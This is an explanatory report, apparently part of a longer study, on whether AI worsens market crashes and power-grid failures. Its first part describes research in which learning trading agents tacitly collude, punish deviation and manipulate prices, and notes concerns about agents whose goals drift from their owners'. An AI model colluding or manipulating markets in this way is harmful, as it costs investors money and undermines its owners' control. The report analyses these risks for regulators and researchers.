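Learning programs can also collude tacitly, keeping their profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises work by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, who found such collusion among simulated speculators that learned to trade on private information. The speculators under-reacted to that information.

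A simplified example shows how speculators can make more money if they all buy less. Two speculators know that a share priced at $10 is really worth $11. Every 1,000 shares they buy push the price up by 10 cents, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,300 shares, the price reaches about $10.67, and each makes about $1,110. If each buys only 2,500, the price stops at $10.50 and each makes $1,250. Other investors are worse off, because the price is further from what the share is worth.

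But either speculator could cheat by buying 3,750 shares while the other holds back, which would make it about $1,410. Price-triggered punishment is one way to prevent this. The speculators can't see each other's orders, but they can see the price, and if it goes above $10.50, both return to competing for a while. Cheating then gains about $160 once and loses about $140 in each round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to make it unprofitable.

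A program can learn this only if it takes later rounds into account. Q-learning for repeated games therefore uses a longer update rule:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation)

Here γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. Buying 3,750 shares brings a higher reward now but causes both speculators to earn less later, so the value of that choice falls. According to the summary, collusion by punishment arises only when prices don't reflect too much of the available information and the speculators' information advantage isn't too large.

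Dou and his co-authors also found collusion that involves no threats. Programs that learn in the same way can acquire the same bias and all trade too timidly. An aggressive trade sometimes loses money through bad luck, and after a few such losses a program stops trying it. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", and it persists even in efficient markets. It closely resembles the hot stove effect, except that the speculators all profit from their mistake, unlike the fund investors, who all lost by running.

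The same thing may happen to the market makers that other traders depend on. In *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024), Rama Cont and Wei Xiong simulated learning market makers, which settled on a wider gap between buying and selling prices than competition would produce. That is a small, constant cost to investors, not a crash. But Dou's group found that collusion among speculators also reduces liquidity, and a less liquid market falls further when someone sells a large amount.

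Researchers still disagree about how easily programs learn to collude. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, simulated two firms setting product prices with a different learning method. The firms could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, but only 36 percent of simulations produced punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. That many rounds would take about 200 years for a program that traded once a day and about 14 hours for one that traded every second. Firms could instead train programs in a simulated market, but the programs would learn to collude with simulated rivals, and real ones might respond differently.

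Another problem is that share prices are very noisy. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, noted that some earlier Q-learning results disappeared when researchers added random noise. This objection is most damaging to collusion by punishment, which requires algorithms to distinguish a rival's cheating from someone else's large order. It is less damaging to shared timidity, which results from bad luck and doesn't require that distinction.

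### Agents that plan ahead

Dou and Goldstein have since studied AI planning, in which an agent works out how its current actions will change the situation it faces later. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* outlines their model, and Knowledge at Wharton reported on the work in October 2026. The model's market has a few well-informed speculators, trend followers who buy because prices are rising, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct wrong prices. The speculators buy aggressively at the same time and push a share above its real worth. The trend followers then buy too, and the speculators can sell to them before the price falls back. The same scheme works in reverse with falling prices.

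A program that considered only the profit on its next trade would have no reason to buy an overpriced share, but an agent that plans ahead might buy it to attract other buyers. This would be worse for stability than timid trading, because the agent would profit from the price swing itself. Human speculators have long known how to do this, but they usually have to trust or talk to each other to do it together. The model is about what planning agents would find profitable, though, and according to FMSB, no firm has yet let AI trade with that much freedom.

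### What simulations can and can't show

Researchers can rerun a simulation with one thing changed, which they can't do with a real crash. Anand and colleagues ran the same fund with and without default, so they know that default risk made the Q-learning investors flee. The experiments also show that panic and collusion can appear without anyone programming them. This is useful for regulators to know, because laws against price-fixing usually require an agreement, and the algorithms colluded without one.

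These simulations can't show how often any of this would happen in a real market. The fund game has no share price, no news and no risk manager. Its investors decide once, and its rules stay the same for half a million rounds. In a real market, a firm would probably replace a program that lost money by repeatedly withdrawing from sound funds, but it might never question one that made money by colluding. So collusion seems more likely than the stampede to survive in practice, provided programs can learn it amid the noise.

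So the claim that AI makes market failures worse, which is part of the priority argument's first premise, depends on artificial experiments and on reasoning about systems that firms haven't deployed. Supporters of the argument call similar evidence speculative when it concerns an AI takeover.

### What regulators have said

Jonathan Hall gave an early version of the official warning in *Monsters in the deep* (2024). Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. He imagined "deep trading agents", neural networks that choose and carry out their own strategies, and worried that they would make markets more brittle and traders' behaviour more alike. Some might even learn to profit by amplifying shocks, for instance by selling an already cheap share ahead of further selling. He stressed that he was seeing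 none of this in the market.

His view had changed little by 15 October 2025, when he told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets. He named herding, where many traders or programs act the same way at once, as something to watch, according to the journalist Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

The committee later accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected this in April 2026 and said it was already running simulations. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the simulations are meant to identify the conditions under which AI trading agents herd and make a crisis worse. In its *Response to TSC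 inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank said it expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms deployed more advanced AI.

In a speech on 30 June, Breeden warned about agents that react in unison. She thought the danger would be greater if the agents' goals drifted from those their owners had set, and she considered it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. She cited no market failure that an agent had caused. She saw the matter as urgent because of the speed of AI progress, which had surprised the Bank that spring.

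In November 2026 Hall warned again, this time that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Financial Policy Committee gave a similar warning in its assessment that month, about agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*). In two and a half years the idea had gone from one member's thought experiment to the committee's official assessment, though it was still a warning about what could happen.

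### Why a market-wide stop is hard to design

Breeden also said in the speech that simulations could explore whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Seers describes this less tentatively, as a measure under consideration.

Controls inside each firm can't stop herding. If 200 firms sell at once, each within its own limits, the market can crash even though every control works as intended.

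But a switch that stops only AI needs a definition of AI trading. FMSB warns that any strict line between AI and other techniques may be artificial or soon out of date. If a fixed-rule program counts as AI because it uses a learned price forecast, the switch could shut down many of the market makers whose buying the market needs. If it doesn't count, firms can avoid the switch by keeping the learned model separate from the program that sends the orders. Stopping all traders avoids this problem, but exchanges already have circuit breakers for that, so only the trigger would be new.

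A trigger that reacts to many programs selling at once would also go off after terrible news, when selling is reasonable. Recognising a faulty model is harder still. Hall recalls an experiment in which a change too small for people to see made a neural network misclassify a picture of a panda. He asks whether a tiny change in prices could similarly flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Anyone can see that the network is wrong about the panda, but it would be extremely difficult to know whether the trading model had failed or had detected something important in the prices.

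There would be little time to find out, so the switch would probably have to be automatic, and it could then misfire like any other automatic control. Learning programs could also strengthen the magnet effect, because a program that has been through a few real or simulated halts might find the exact point at which selling early becomes profitable.

Stopping one market also leaves others open. If the switch stopped a firm after it had bought shares in London but before it had sold matching futures in Chicago, the firm would be left with a risk it never meant to take. Regulators in several countries would have to agree on both when to stop trading and when to restart it.

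Breeden also suggests including public goals in what agents are trained to achieve. One reason for caution, from Hall's speech, is that a program pursues whatever measure its reward specifies, even when that measure only stands in for what people want. If regulators penalised agents for trading in a falling market, for example, the agents might learn to stay out of it entirely, and buyers would disappear when they were most needed.

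### Why AI might steady markets instead

AI could also make crashes rarer. If a program reads company accounts and economic news faster than any analyst, it could recognise sooner that a share has fallen too far, and buy it. In the fund experiment, the language models were less prone to withdraw their money than the Q-learning programs, and never withdrew it from a strong fund. Their disagreement could even be useful in a market, since a price stops falling only when somebody disagrees with the sellers. Hall concedes that the financial system might be just as diverse as today's if AI replaced every human trader.

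The risk to a market depends heavily on whether trading programs make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 programs each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding to sell on a given day. If their mistakes are independent, about ten sell, the other 90 can buy from them, and more than half almost never sell on the same day. If all 100 use the same model and make the same mistakes, nobody sells wrongly on nine days out of ten and they all do on the tenth, even though each program is as reliable as before. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* makes the same point about theories in which markets turn the decisions of individually naive traders into sensible prices. Those theories assume independent errors, but the errors of programs with similar training data or the same underlying model may not be independent.

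Hall expects the programs to become more alike. Money moves to whichever strategy performs best, and once firms agree on the best kind of model, they have little reason to pay for a different one. He compares this to the 1990s, when investment banks and hedge funds hired mathematicians to copy the methods of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize winners among its founders. The strategy worked until the Asian and Russian financial crises, and in 1998 the US Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue of the fund.

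That is a good argument, but its main example shows human traders herding without any AI, so replacing them with AI wouldn't necessarily make things worse. Whether it does will depend partly on how many firms end up relying on the same few models. Regulators would have to ask the firms about this, because they can't learn it from a simulation.

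## How automatic control fails on a power grid

A power grid depends on automatic control even more than a market does. An exchange can stop trading for five minutes while people work out what went wrong, but a grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment.

### Keeping the frequency steady

Most large generators are heavy spinning machines, and all those on a connected grid turn in step. If one power station suddenly shuts down, customers keep drawing as much power as before, and the difference comes out of the energy stored in the other machines' rotation. Those machines slow down, and the grid frequency falls with them. A short formula gives the speed of the fall in the first instant:

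initial rate of frequency change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × E)

Here f0 is the normal frequency in hertz (cycles per second), ΔP is generation minus demand in megawatts, and E is the rotational energy stored in all the machines, in megawatt-seconds. The result is in hertz per second and is negative when generation is less than demand. The 2 appears because rotational energy depends on the square of a machine's speed, so a machine that loses 2 percent of its energy slows by about 1 percent.

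Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 150,000 megawatt-seconds of energy stored in its spinning machines and loses a 1,500-megawatt power station. The frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,500 / 300,000, or 0.25 hertz per second. Continental Europe begins cutting off customers automatically at 49 hertz, which this grid would reach in four seconds if nothing else responded. With half the stored energy, it would take two seconds. Solar panels and most wind turbines connect through electronics and normally add nothing to the stored energy, so engineers worry about replacing too many spinning machines with them.

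This resistance to changes in speed, called inertia, only slows the fall in frequency. Within seconds, governors at power stations raise output in proportion to the fall. With a typical setting, a 500-megawatt unit adds 20 megawatts for each 0.1 hertz. That stops the fall but leaves the frequency too low, because a governor adds power only while the frequency is below normal. Automatic generation control, a program in the control centre, then adjusts the output of selected power stations every few seconds until the frequency is back to normal, usually within minutes. Operators do the slower and less routine work, such as starting another power station or switching a line. They also plan each day so that the grid could survive losing any one line or generator, a standard called N-1.

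Protection systems often act in less than a tenth of a second. Each one measures conditions only at its own location, so it disconnects equipment even if the grid needs it. Other relays disconnect whole districts when the frequency falls too far, so that the remaining supply is enough for everyone else.

### Why voltage is a different problem

Frequency is practically the same everywhere on a connected grid, so a power station hundreds of kilometres away can help correct it. Voltage varies from place to place and needs correcting nearby. The main tool for this is reactive power, the part of the power flow that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the grid's equipment without delivering any energy. Feeding reactive power into the grid raises the local voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Engineers measure reactive power in megavars.

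A long power line creates reactive power through its voltage and uses it up through its current, in proportion to the square of the current. A line that creates 100 megavars might also use up 100 when busy. At half the current it uses up only 25, and the other 75 push the voltage up. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) explains that this is why high voltages are most common on lightly loaded grids. On a sunny day, rooftop panels meet much of the local demand, so less power flows over the long lines.

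A grid can therefore have plenty of power and a normal frequency while its voltage drifts towards the level at which protection systems start disconnecting equipment.

### Ohio, August 2003

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. Computer failures began at 14:14 at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, according to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Two parts of the alarm software had tried to change the same data at the same moment, and the program got stuck. The main alarm server failed at 14:41 and its backup at 14:54, according to IT World Canada.

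The software gave no sign that it had stopped working. Operators saw no alarms and assumed nothing was wrong. They even discounted phone calls warning them that conditions on their grid were getting worse (The Register, 2004). The regional grid operator in Indiana might have noticed, but an engineer there had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that checks the state of the network, then gone to lunch without switching it back on.

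Starting at 15:05, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and disconnected. When a line disconnects, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. If three equal lines each carry 80 percent of their safe limit, losing one puts the other two at 120 percent. They heat up, the metal expands, and they sag closer to any trees underneath. In Ohio the extra power also overloaded the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, which began failing at 15:39.

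At 16:05:57 another large line, Sammis-Star, disconnected, although no tree had touched it. Its protection relay measured a high current and a low voltage, as it would during a short circuit, and disconnected the line. From then on, relays caused most of the disconnections. By 16:10:45, less than five minutes later, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Soon afterwards it broke into several islands, most of which didn't have enough generation.

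So operators had almost two hours to act, perhaps by deliberately cutting power to part of the Cleveland area, followed by a few minutes in which nobody could have done much. The alarm fault mattered because it kept them from using those two hours. But *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid reliability industry body NERC, blamed the people and organisations responsible for the software and the trees, not the software or trees themselves, and remarked that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". The task force's most urgent recommendation was to make the reliability rules legally mandatory, with substantial penalties.

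### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout happened much faster and did not involve silent alarms. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate it. The panel's conclusions are in the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describes the 472-page report in detail.

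On the morning of 28 April 2025, Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts, and solar and wind output was normal for the season. Shortly after noon, power on the grid began to swing back and forth. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure, which included reducing exports and reconnecting lines inside Spain. The swings died down, but less power was now flowing over more lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

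| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First swings, from unstable power electronics in southern Spain | |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second swings, between distant parts of the European grid | |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output | About 500 MW |
| | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
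| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in several regions | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects | |

More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

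Absorbing reactive power lowers voltage, and Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb it in a fixed ratio to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 megavars while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 after cutting its output to 50, even if the voltage was already too high. A plant that disconnected absorbed none, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants and brought them closer to disconnecting too. The trading firms' pauses in the flash crash of 2010 had a similar effect.

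The safety margin was also very small. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, but generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on when they had started operating. Some owners had set their generators' protection systems to disconnect at even lower voltages, or without the short delay that lets a brief spike pass.

Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These large coils absorb reactive power, and at 12:32 about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of them a few minutes earlier, when the swings briefly pulled the voltage down. Operators had to switch the reactors by hand, and the collapse took about 90 seconds. In this respect the grid had too little automation, and the panel recommends controlling the reactors automatically.

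The existing automatic defences worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Engineers had built them for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, so they disconnected customers. That does not correct a high voltage and can raise it further by taking more load off the lines. More inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. When the panel simulated the same events with much more inertia, Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe.

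### The argument over blame

The Spanish grid operator, the companies that own the power stations and the government all published their own accounts in the summer of 2025.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the grid operator, blamed the generators. It found that some plants had disconnected while the voltage was still within the permitted range, and that others had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required. It argued that its own planning for the day was sound, provided everyone met their obligations.

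The electricity companies' association, aelēc, commissioned a report that blamed Red Eléctrica for the blackout. According to Strategic Energy's *“The blackout could have been prevented,” states the latest aelėc report* (2025), the operator had only 117 megavars of absorption available in Andalusia, out of a possible 1,550. Reconnecting lines to calm the swings then added about 2,400 megavars to a system with a margin of 3,300. On this view, running more conventional power stations that morning would have prevented the blackout.

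The Spanish government blamed both the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and the power stations. According to La Moncloa's *The Government of Spain presents the report on the causes* (2025), Red Eléctrica had scheduled ten thermal power stations to control the voltage on 28 April. One reported the evening before that it would be unavailable, and the operator didn't replace it for the middle of the day. The stations that ran failed to regulate the voltage as the rules required. The government also found no evidence of a cyberattack.

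The disagreement is over how much spare capacity an operator should keep in case other companies break the rules. The panel's findings partly support both sides. It confirmed that some plants disconnected too early and that several large generators often missed their reactive-power targets, but also that more spare capacity could have stopped the cascade. The rules were weak, since they didn't specify how quickly a conventional generator had to respond or set a financial penalty for a poor response. UKERC adds that Red Eléctrica had already noticed that renewable plants weren't helping to control the voltage and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

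ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists many interacting factors and no single cause, and the panel declined to assign liability. The panel included regulators as well as grid operators, and its two leaders came from Austria and Hungary, which the blackout didn't affect. This makes it less likely that ENTSO-E, an association of grid operators, went easy on one of its members.

That job falls to Spain's competition and markets regulator, the CNMC. Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the regulator opened a case against Red Eléctrica for a "very serious" infringement and 19 cases over other companies' power stations, but stressed that the cases did not in themselves attribute the blackout to anyone. By early December it had calculated the first fines, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas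 las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). It expects to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

### Neither blackout involved a learning system

Under the four-way test, both blackouts count as failures of fixed-rule automation. People had chosen the thresholds at which relays disconnected lines in Ohio and generators in Spain. The alarm program in Ohio was ordinary software with a bug, and the renewable plants in Spain followed a fixed ratio that regulators had approved. The panel's diagram of causes includes manual switches, narrow margins and badly chosen settings, but no system that had learned its behaviour from data. Neither blackout involved an AI agent, and AI's electricity demand played no known part. The sudden disconnection of data centres has since become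 a separate problem.

The first half of the priority argument's first premise is well supported on power grids. Keith Bell, a British power engineer quoted by UKERC, counts one or two major outages somewhere in the world in an average year. These two cases don't support the second half, that AI makes such failures worse. The remedies don't involve AI research. Trimming trees, checking protection settings and automating some coils would have helped Ohio and Spain more than any progress in machine learning, and ENTSO-E notes that the technology for its recommendations already exists.

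### What machine learning does in control rooms

Forecasting is the most established use of machine learning in grid operation. Britain's grid operator uses solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit group whose models learn from satellite images and weather data. A bad forecast can leave the grid short of power, but operators hold reserves for that. Governors also respond to a shortage, whatever caused it. Forecasts are easy to check because the actual output is known a few hours later.

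AI that advises operators is at an earlier stage. In 2025 California's grid operator was preparing to try a generative AI program that reads reports of equipment outages, which engineers had searched by hand. This may save a lot of tedious work. If the program fails, it will probably be by missing an important line in a report, which an overworked engineer can also do.

A learning program could do the most damage in closed-loop control, where a system acts on its own decisions without a person's approval. Some closed-loop control exists at the edges of the grid, where owners of large batteries use software, partly based on machine learning, to decide when to charge and when to sell. The same program can therefore trade electricity and control grid equipment. People still make the main switching decisions on high-voltage networks, and there is no well-documented case of a machine-learning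 system running such a network alone.

*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype in the control centre of China's Jiangsu province. The program exchanges data with the centre's main software every five minutes and works out how to keep voltages within limits while reducing the power lost in the lines. It learned by trial and error, like the simulated investors who fled from sound funds. It finds an answer in under a second and did well on snapshots of the real grid. However, a snapshot can't show how the grid would have developed after a wrong decision.

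### A learned controller against written rules

Researchers can study wrong decisions more safely in a simulator. The French grid operator RTE has run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which a program manages a simulated grid in five-minute steps. The program can reconnect lines or change how they join at a substation to redirect power away from overloaded lines. A line disconnects if it stays overloaded too long, and the run ends if the grid collapses.

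*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) examines one of the leading entries, which came in two versions. The rule-based version tried out a list of promising actions in the simulator and picked the best. The learned version used a neural network that had first imitated the rule-based one and then practised by itself. The researchers improved both, mainly by choosing actions that would keep the grid stable even if it then lost another line. This N-1 standard, which human operators already use, raised the rule-based version's score by 27 percent. The improved learned version did about as well as the improved rule-based one, with much less computing.

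This result is useful because speed matters on a large grid, where a program can't try every possible action in time. But it is a modest result for machine learning, because the biggest gain in reliability came from an old engineering principle that a person had written into the program.

In a 2024 follow-up, several of the same researchers studied how such controllers fail. They collected about 40,000 data points from failed runs by three programs on a larger simulated grid and sorted them into five typical kinds of failure. They also trained a separate model to predict whether the grid would survive, and it was right in 87 percent of cases. An operator could use its warnings to decide when to take over from the controller. But roughly one prediction in eight was wrong, so the model would either miss some collapses or raise many false alarms, and operators learn to ignore an alarm that is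 often false.

The simulator also leaves out much of what happened in Spain. The competition is mostly about overloaded lines, but the Spanish lines carried too little power. The whole Iberian cascade would have fit within one of the simulator's five-minute steps.

### Rare conditions and advice that people trust

A learning program is most reliable in situations similar to those it trained on, and serious grid failures are rare. ENTSO-E describes the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 as the first of its kind. A controller trained on every earlier day of European grid operation would have had no example of a collapse from high voltage. It might still have coped if it had learned enough about how voltage behaves in general, but nobody could have known that in advance from its record on ordinary days.

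Simulated disasters can fill some of the gap if the simulator correctly models how equipment behaves. In Spain, it probably would have been wrong. Protection settings differed from what the rules required, and neither Red Eléctrica nor the local network companies could observe most of the small rooftop systems that disconnected. Even afterwards, investigators had too few high-speed measurements to reconstruct the swings fully, according to Digital Substation. A controller trained on a simulated grid where every plant obeyed the rules would have learned to rely on support that the real plants didn't provide.

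A program that learns from human operators has a related weakness. Spanish and French operators had used their procedure against power swings for years, and the records would have contained many examples of it working and none of it leading to a blackout. A program that imitated them would therefore very likely have recommended it again on 28 April. The operators made the same choice, so this is a reason to doubt that the program would have done better than they did, but not to think it would have done worse.

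The other main worry is that people will trust a program's advice too readily. In Ohio in 2003, for example, the software only displayed alarms, yet operators believed their screens over the people phoning them because the screens were usually right. An advisory program that is right 99 times out of 100 would probably earn the same trust, and its one wrong answer might look just as confident as the others. A plausible but wrong recommendation is in one way worse than a missing alarm, because it gives operators a reason to stop looking for problems themselves.

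Grid operators could partly protect against bad advice by running every recommendation through a conventional physical model of the grid before acting on it, much as trading firms check an AI's orders against limits that don't rely on AI. This would catch advice that overloads a line, but not an error that the physical model shares, such as a wrong assumption about when generators disconnect. The check also takes time. One of the main reasons for wanting advisory programs is to run the grid closer to its limits, and if operators do so, they will have less time to respond when the advice is wrong.

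## AI data centres that drop off the grid within seconds

So far AI affects power grids much more through the electricity it uses than through its advice to operators. Companies train and run AI models in data centres, the largest of which use as much power as a city. When the grid's voltage dips, data centres can switch to their own batteries and generators in a fraction of a second. In Northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, three such episodes since 2024 have each cut demand on the grid by about 1,500 megawatts or more.

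### Why a brief dip sends a data centre to its batteries

A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage nearby until a protection system disconnects the line, usually within a tenth of a second. In a house the lights may flicker. A server can crash if its power fails for even a few hundredths of a second, so data centres have uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), which switch the computers to batteries as soon as the voltage drops. The batteries last long enough to start a diesel generator if the grid doesn't recover. The computers keep running, but they stop drawing power from the grid.

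How quickly a data centre returns to the grid depends on its equipment, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. A battery UPS normally goes back to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS, which keeps the computers running with a heavy flywheel while a diesel engine starts, usually stays on the engine until someone switches it back by hand. Some data centres also have a control that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, moves the site to backup power until someone reconnects it.

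Counting dips is sensible for a single building, since several in a row suggest a problem with the grid. But power lines also produce repeated dips in normal operation. After a fault, equipment at the ends of the line automatically tries to reconnect it, because the cause is often a lightning strike or a falling branch that has already gone. If the fault is still there, each attempt causes another dip, so one broken part on one line can give a data centre its three dips in a few seconds.

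The sites drop off the grid together because a dip reaches them all at once and many have similar settings. Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services writing in his own name, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus. They chose cautious settings because switching to battery power costs almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers is expensive. The trading firms' pauses in the flash crash of 2010 followed the same pattern.

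### Why losing demand is as disturbing as losing a power station

A sudden drop in demand makes the spinning generators speed up, so the grid frequency rises. Governors reduce the output of power stations, but a station running at its minimum can't go any lower. If the frequency rises far enough, protection systems start disconnecting generators, which could turn the surplus of power into a shortage. The voltage also rises, because lightly loaded lines push it up, as they did before the Iberian blackout. High voltage can cause more data centres to disconnect, which raises the voltage further.

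NERC notes that planners had prepared for big losses of generation but not for simultaneous losses of demand on this scale. They know a power station's maximum output, but the demand that a group of data centres could drop at once depends on settings inside private buildings.

Data centres create a second hazard when they reconnect, because operators have turned power stations down by then. If every site reconnects at once, the grid is suddenly short of power. Power stations would have to add about 127 megawatts a minute if 3,800 megawatts of demand returned evenly over half an hour, but if it all returned in one second, the effect would be like suddenly losing 3,800 megawatts of generation. NERC therefore recommends that operators agree with each large site on how quickly it may reconnect.

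### Virginia, July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects against voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Equipment at each end tried to reconnect the line three times, with the first attempts simultaneous, and nearby customers had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip took the voltage down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for at most 66 milliseconds. The grid's protection systems worked correctly every time.

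The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all from data centres and all because of their own equipment. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third voltage dip, 16 seconds after the first, and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to how the line's reconnection attempts interacted with the dip counters. The frequency rose from 60 hertz to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage peaked at 7 percent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which feed reactive power into the grid.

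A similar event in the same area removed about 1,500 megawatts in February 2025.

### Virginia, 22 July 2026

The next large event was more than twice as big. A wire on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, presented the preliminary findings of PJM, which operates the grid in all or part of 13 states, together with those of Dominion, the local utility. Dominion's timeline includes these events:

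| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again |
| 7:56:25–7:56:30 | Another attempt from each end fails |
| 7:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves |
| 7:57:25–7:57:30 | The last attempts fail and the line stays off |
| 7:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 7:57:40–7:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect |
| 7:59:05–7:59:55 | Two reactors connect to absorb reactive power |

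Data centres near the line would have had four voltage dips in about 21 seconds before the first wave disconnected, which fits a counter set to three. This is an inference, because PJM has so far said only that the likely cause is how the sites respond to voltage disturbances. PJM attributes the second wave to high voltage caused by the first, though the line's last failed attempts, 10 to 15 seconds earlier, may also have contributed.

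The figures don't fully agree yet, though the differences don't change the basic picture. The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800. PJM also measured a drop in demand of 3,779 megawatts at 7:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. The first press reports said "more than 3 GW", and by November PJM (2026) was saying nearly 3.9 GW.

The formula for the initial rate of frequency change gives an idea of how hard a loss of 3.8 gigawatts pushes the grid. PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, the connected grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. Assume that its spinning machines held 1.5 million megawatt-seconds of energy that morning. This is a round guess, not a measurement. If all 3,800 megawatts had left at once, the frequency would have started to rise at

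60 × 3,800 / (2 × 1,500,000) = 0.076 hertz per second

With stored energy of 1 million or 2 million megawatt-seconds, the rate would be 0.114 or 0.057 hertz per second. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz. At the calculated rate, it would have reached that peak in a little over a second and kept rising if power stations hadn't reduced their output.

No widespread blackout followed. PJM reported no significant effect on reliability, and it brought the imbalance back within the permitted limit in nine minutes (the rules allow thirty). The data centres returned to grid power within half an hour. But McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that a company's network of sensors had detected the disturbance well outside Virginia, as far away as Chicago.

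The frequency rose by about 0.024 hertz for each gigawatt lost. At that ratio, a loss of around 20 gigawatts would raise it by half a hertz, enough to cause real trouble. This crude estimate suggests that on such a large grid, high voltage near the data centres is the more immediate danger. A small grid is more vulnerable to frequency changes. On the example grid in the previous section, with a tenth of the stored energy assumed here, the frequency would initially rise by more than 0.6 hertz per second.

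Northern Virginia could also lose far more load than it did in the July event. Dominion reports peak demand of about 4,250 and 2,190 megawatts for its two main groups of data centres, which adds up to over 6,400 megawatts, though the two peaks may not coincide. PJM's 2025 forecast, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, was for peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 of them.

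### Power swings during AI training

Training a large AI model can disturb the grid even when no power line has failed. The training runs on many thousands of chips, which calculate at the same time and then exchange results before starting the next step. They use a lot of power while calculating and less while waiting for each other, so the whole site's power demand can rise and fall every few seconds or faster.

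As an invented example, suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1,000 watts when calculating and 400 when waiting. If they all switch together, demand swings by 60 megawatts. If each chip spent half its time in each state and switched independently, total demand would typically stray from its average by only about 0.1 megawatts. This is roughly why an ordinary data centre serving millions of separate users has much smoother demand.

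Regular swings in a data centre's power demand can do more harm than their size suggests. Power can move back and forth between distant parts of a grid, as it did in Europe shortly before the Iberian blackout. Large grids have natural rhythms for this movement, with each cycle often taking between one and ten seconds. If a training run's demand happens to rise and fall in time with one of these rhythms, it could build up a large oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes send a child on a swing higher. A run that crashes is a different problem, because demand drops abruptly and may return just as abruptly when the run restarts.

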